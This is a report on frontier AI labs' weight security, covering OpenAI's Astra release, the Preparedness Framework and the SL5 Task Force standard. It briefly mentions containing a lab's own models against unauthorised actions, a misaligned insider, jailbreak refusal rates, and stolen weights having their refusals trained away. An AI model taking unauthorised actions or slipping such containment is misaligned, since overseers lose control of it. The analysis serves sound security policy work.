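On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The announcement said the safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it did not list theft of the weights or set a security requirement for them. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

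Whether this complied with the Preparedness Framework depends on how one reads its rule about halting. OpenAI never reported a complete halt. It paused work that did not meet its new controls, continued smaller-scale work under them, and restarted a large training run on August 28, before it formally designated Astra as Critical. In its defence, OpenAI had found on August 7 only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The framework also does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, so the company could argue that its new internal controls were the standard.

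That defence may satisfy the commitment's wording, but it makes the commitment almost impossible to check. Outsiders know that OpenAI considers Astra's safeguards sufficient, but they don't know what standard it applied to the weights. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18 it said it would "evolve" the framework, but the April 2025 version appears to be the latest one published. On October 29 OpenAI updated a different document, its Model Spec, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a public roadmap for how its models should behave.

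The omission matters because most of the safeguards on the released model depend on OpenAI keeping control of it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also uses separate systems to monitor for misuse and limits access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the monitoring or access limits, and could try to train the refusals away.

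The thief would also gain a tool for further attacks. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A stolen copy could give a less capable group this ability, which is one of the main advantages state attackers have.

Some of the controls OpenAI introduced in August would also make theft harder. It reduced standing access privileges and isolated higher-risk work from the internet, which would hinder a human intruder. But OpenAI designed these measures largely to contain its own models, so they may help against the misaligned insider that concerns the SL5 Task Force. They give little indication of how OpenAI would stop a foreign intelligence service that had recruited an employee.

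Google's framework would not have called for strong security for a model like Astra either. Its only Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyberattacks is paired with security level 2+, which is not meant to stop attacks by states.

### Does Nevo's criticism still hold?

In his proposal for a national SL5 programme, Nevo argued that leading AI companies' public commitments show they "do not currently plan to robustly secure their systems". He wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a level that would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. He also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to "any concrete security measures, benchmarks, or processes", even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

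Nevo's example from Google is out of date. He was citing version 2.0 of the FSF, and level 2+ now addresses the two groups that he said SL2 would miss. However, Google still recommends less than SL3 for these models. It can also choose something weaker than it recommends, so Nevo overstated Google's commitment when he described SL2 as its "plan".

His statement about OpenAI was too strong even when he wrote it. The version of the Preparedness Framework he cited already required specific practices for models rated High, including multi-factor authentication and third-party audits. He was right that the framework had no benchmark, and OpenAI's 2026 documents don't include one either. This criticism is more serious since the Astra release, because OpenAI has now gone beyond High without publishing the security standard for the next level.

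Nevo blames incentives. Companies compete closely, so a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground if its rivals do not. Labs also bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. He notes that if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would be unaffected in peacetime.

Google's explanation for its caution overlaps with the first of these points. If the whole field adopted SL4 together, no company would fall behind its competitors by paying for it. But each company would still bear only part of the harm from a theft, so even in an industry-wide agreement, companies could settle on less security than the public would want.

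## Have the labs taken part in the SL5 effort or endorsed it?

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Standard, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind. None of the three companies is known to have endorsed or adopted the Standard. The Task Force says it is building prototypes with frontier labs, but it doesn't name the labs, and no lab is known to have confirmed this.

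An engineer can attend a workshop or let the Task Force publish their name without their employer making any decision. Building a prototype with the Task Force would take some of the company's staff time or money. Only an endorsement or a decision to adopt the controls would show what the company thinks of the Standard.

### Who came to the meetings

Almost everything public about the labs' participation comes from the Task Force and its host, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). They say the work had two tracks. Lab decision-makers joined national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip providers on an executive track, which advised on strategy and obstacles. Security engineers from the labs joined a technical track, which had working groups on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues say the technical track developed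 and stress-tested the controls, and describe the whole Standard as "developed collaboratively" with frontier labs.

Reports of the group's size vary, probably because it grew as the work went on. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of about 40 people working "quietly", and the Institute for Security and Technology's project page gives approximately 50. The March 2026 draft puts 100 people on the technical track alone. The institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published the same month, gives a total of over 100 across both tracks.

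These figures don't show how many participants worked for labs, or which labs. A company would count as taking part in work "developed collaboratively" whether it sent one engineer to one workshop or lent several people for months.

### The 19 named contributors

The acknowledgments in version 0.1 are better evidence because they name people who agreed to appear. Several are chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security:

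| Listed affiliation | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jason Clinton (deputy CISO), Jarrah Bloomfield, Keri Warr, Paul Crowley |
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey (CISO) |
| Formerly Google or Google DeepMind | Vijay Bolina (CISO, Google DeepMind), Phil Venables (CISO, Google Cloud), Eric Grosse (vice president, security and privacy engineering, Google) |
| Formerly US government | Rob Joyce (cybersecurity director, NSA), Steven Hernandez (CISO, US Agency for International Development) |
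| Other organisations | Jason Kichen (Fluidstack), Dominic Rizzo (ZeroRISC), Omer Nevo and Gil Gekker (Irregular), Evan Miyazono (Atlas Computing), Kristian Rönn (Lucid Computing), Tanya Verma (Tinfoil), Jason Kikta (Automox) |
| None given | David A. Dalrymple, known as davidad |

(Omer Nevo is not the Sella Nevo who led the RAND study.)

Five of the 19 people acknowledged work for a frontier lab, four at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Stuckey runs security at OpenAI and Clinton is second in charge of security at Anthropic, so both companies' security leadership must know about the effort. They are also best placed to say which controls a lab could accept. But the acknowledgments don't list what each person contributed, so it's unclear whether Stuckey, for example, helped design the Weight Enclaves or only commented once on a draft.

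Google's position is less clear. Nobody on the list currently works at Google or Google DeepMind, whereas the other two labs each have current employees on it. Bolina, Venables and Grosse had all left their Google posts by the time of the draft, and Bloomfield is listed as a former Google employee who now works at Anthropic. Current Google staff may still have taken part, because the list includes only people who wanted the Task Force to acknowledge them, and most participants are not on it.

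Thiergart and colleagues state that being named reflects an individual's "informative contributions" and does not necessarily represent that person's views or their endorsement of everything in the document. So the list doesn't establish that Stuckey agrees with the whole draft, let alone that OpenAI does. A contributor could support most of the draft but object to a few controls, which would be unsurprising given its many open questions.

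The list of contributors was unfinished in March. One note said it would be updated "in the coming days", and another said it would stay in progress for a few weeks while members replied. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the introductory page of the web edition updated on June 4, repeats the claim about collaboration with labs. The page has the same six authors and version number but no list of contributors, so it doesn't show whether anyone joined or withdrew after March.

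### The prototype data centre

Building a prototype with the Task Force would be a much larger commitment from a lab than a name in the acknowledgments. The Task Force has planned prototypes since its time at IST, and IST's project page lists security measures for whole computing clusters among the expected results.

Sources describe the labs' part in this work differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's profile of Thiergart says the team prototypes key components "in coordination with industry and government stakeholders", who may not include any labs. Her biography in MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* says the team is "currently prototyping mock SL5 datacenters in coordination with frontier AI labs". The same page, which recruits research fellows to work with the team, says the Task Force will build a prototype SL5 data centre "this year together with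 frontier AI labs". The page is undated, but it calls Thiergart a 2026 fellow of another organisation, so "this year" is probably 2026.

"In coordination with" could mean that a lab is paying for the work, lending engineers, or answering occasional questions about how its researchers use their computers. "Together with" suggests closer involvement, but it describes a plan and appears in a notice written to attract applicants.

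Under the plan, fellows could go to "our datacenter" and physically test its components, implement an air gap and measure its effect on researchers' productivity, or study how to buy hardware and software for an SL5 site. They might also work directly with labs and "affiliated teams" on designs that keep costs down. Guy, a Task Force engineer who goes by his first name only, leads the data-centre project. The phrase "our datacenter" suggests that the Task Force has or expects to have its own site. If so, a lab could take part without contributing its own buildings or models.

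The Foresight Institute's profile of Thiergart describes another way of working with labs, in which the Task Force writes standards, builds proofs of concept and advises labs. Advising labs would fit the phrase "in coordination with" quite well.

So far, the only source for the claim about the prototype is the Task Force itself. General web searches, and one aimed at Anthropic, found no page on which a lab confirms the prototype or mentions the Task Force by name. The searches did not cover OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's own websites, or any lab's system cards, so a confirmation could exist. A lab might also have security reasons not to discuss the design of its future data centres.

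Anthropic's mock secure research environment is an obvious candidate for one of these prototypes. Both projects test air-gapped work, try to measure how much productivity is lost, and seem to date from 2026. Four Anthropic employees are among the contributors, so ideas could easily have passed between the teams.

But no source found connects the two projects, and they differ on physical security. Anthropic did little on it in its prototype, while the Task Force puts it first in its list of projects for fellows. The two teams could have arrived at the same experiment separately, because RAND had already called for complete network isolation at SL5, and anyone who took that seriously would want to know how much it slowed researchers down.

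### Has any company endorsed the Standard?

The same searches found no statement in which Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind endorses the Task Force or its Standard. The closest is in IST's annual report, where Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive and a co-author of the draft, writes that the CISO of an AI lab encouraged the team to keep pushing to raise the bar for security. He names neither the person nor the lab. The encouragement was private, and a company could agree with it while rejecting half of the controls.

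The report says that another IST project, on AI risk, inspired Anthropic to launch a tracker on its Transparency Hub. If a lab had publicly backed the SL5 Standard by then, IST would have had good reason to mention that too. The lack of any such mention is only weak evidence about what happened afterwards, because the report came out in the same month as the draft.

IST's funding doesn't settle the question either. IST had support from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, when it set up the Task Force. IST lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS among its 2025 donors, but as supporters of the institute as a whole, which also works on ransomware, school cybersecurity and nuclear crises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not on the list, though some donors are anonymous.

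A lab's safety framework also doesn't count as support for the Standard just because it uses similar terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's levels, and OpenAI refers to NIST SP 800-53. The Task Force built its draft on both, so the resemblance comes from shared sources. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the draft by almost a year.

A lab's lack of endorsement does not mean it has refused to take part. Thiergart and colleagues invite labs to collaborate, comment on the draft or share their experience of implementing it, and a lab can do all three without taking a public position. The Task Force aims to give labs the option of SL5, so a lab can sensibly help design the standard before knowing whether it will want to use it.

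No lab has given this as its reason, however, and no source found explains why a company would let its staff contribute while withholding its own support. The closest material is Thiergart's account, in her talk *Security*, of what makes SL5 hard for labs:

- Many of their technical staff, some perhaps in posts nobody else could fill, are not US citizens, and US clearances take too long for the industry.
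- Splitting up information as strictly as government insider-threat programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs".
- Engineers don't want to move to remote places to work beside the data centres.

Thiergart presented these as constraints that a workable SL5 has to respect, and the draft's five sensitivity levels for staff are partly a response to them. They would be understandable reasons for a company to hesitate, but she was speaking ten months before the draft came out, so they can't be taken as the labs' opinion of it.

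She also suggested that governments reward labs for investing in SL4 and SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. This implies that she didn't expect the labs' own interest in security to be enough, which is similar to Nevo's argument about incentives.

### Has any lab adopted it?

No lab is known to have adopted the Standard, and the available evidence on the labs' security makes full adoption very unlikely. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, that some advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that a few were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

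A later press report also puts the frontier labs roughly two levels short of SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carries a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* story, cites two people familiar with the matter who placed the labs at or just below SL3. The summary doesn't identify who made the assessments. Reuters could not verify the claim, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its requests for comment.

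A lab could have adopted part of the draft without announcing it. For example, it might have asked a chip supplier for a security feature or drawn up plans for a shielded building. Version 0.1 was written to prompt slow preparations like these, which would not raise the lab's current security level. Outsiders might not learn of them for years, because the draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings.

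The Task Force is trying to make SL5 easier to adopt. It has released a free interactive catalogue of the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 controls, which serve as a baseline for SL5, and plans to map those controls to its own requirements in later versions. The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the Task Force's work as turning SL5 into "an adoptable standard for AI companies", and that work is still under way.

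It is also trying to work through government. MATS says the fellows' possible projects include working with NIST (the US standards agency) and "lab stakeholders" on voluntary industry standards. In July 2026, NIST held a two-day workshop on the security of AI data centres. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists Thiergart as presenting the Standard and her colleague Luis Cosio as presenting AI705, which adapts the intelligence community's construction rules to AI data centres.

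Speakers came from AWS, Cisco, Qualcomm and other suppliers, but the agenda lists none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Staff from those three labs may have been in the audience. A speaking slot doesn't mean that NIST endorses the Standard.

Two other talks in Thiergart's session may matter more to the labs in the short term. RAND presented a standard for SL3, the level the labs are reportedly at or just below. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI developers, presented a framework for its own data-centre security standard. If that framework borrows from the SL5 draft, labs could end up following some of the Task Force's controls without having endorsed them.
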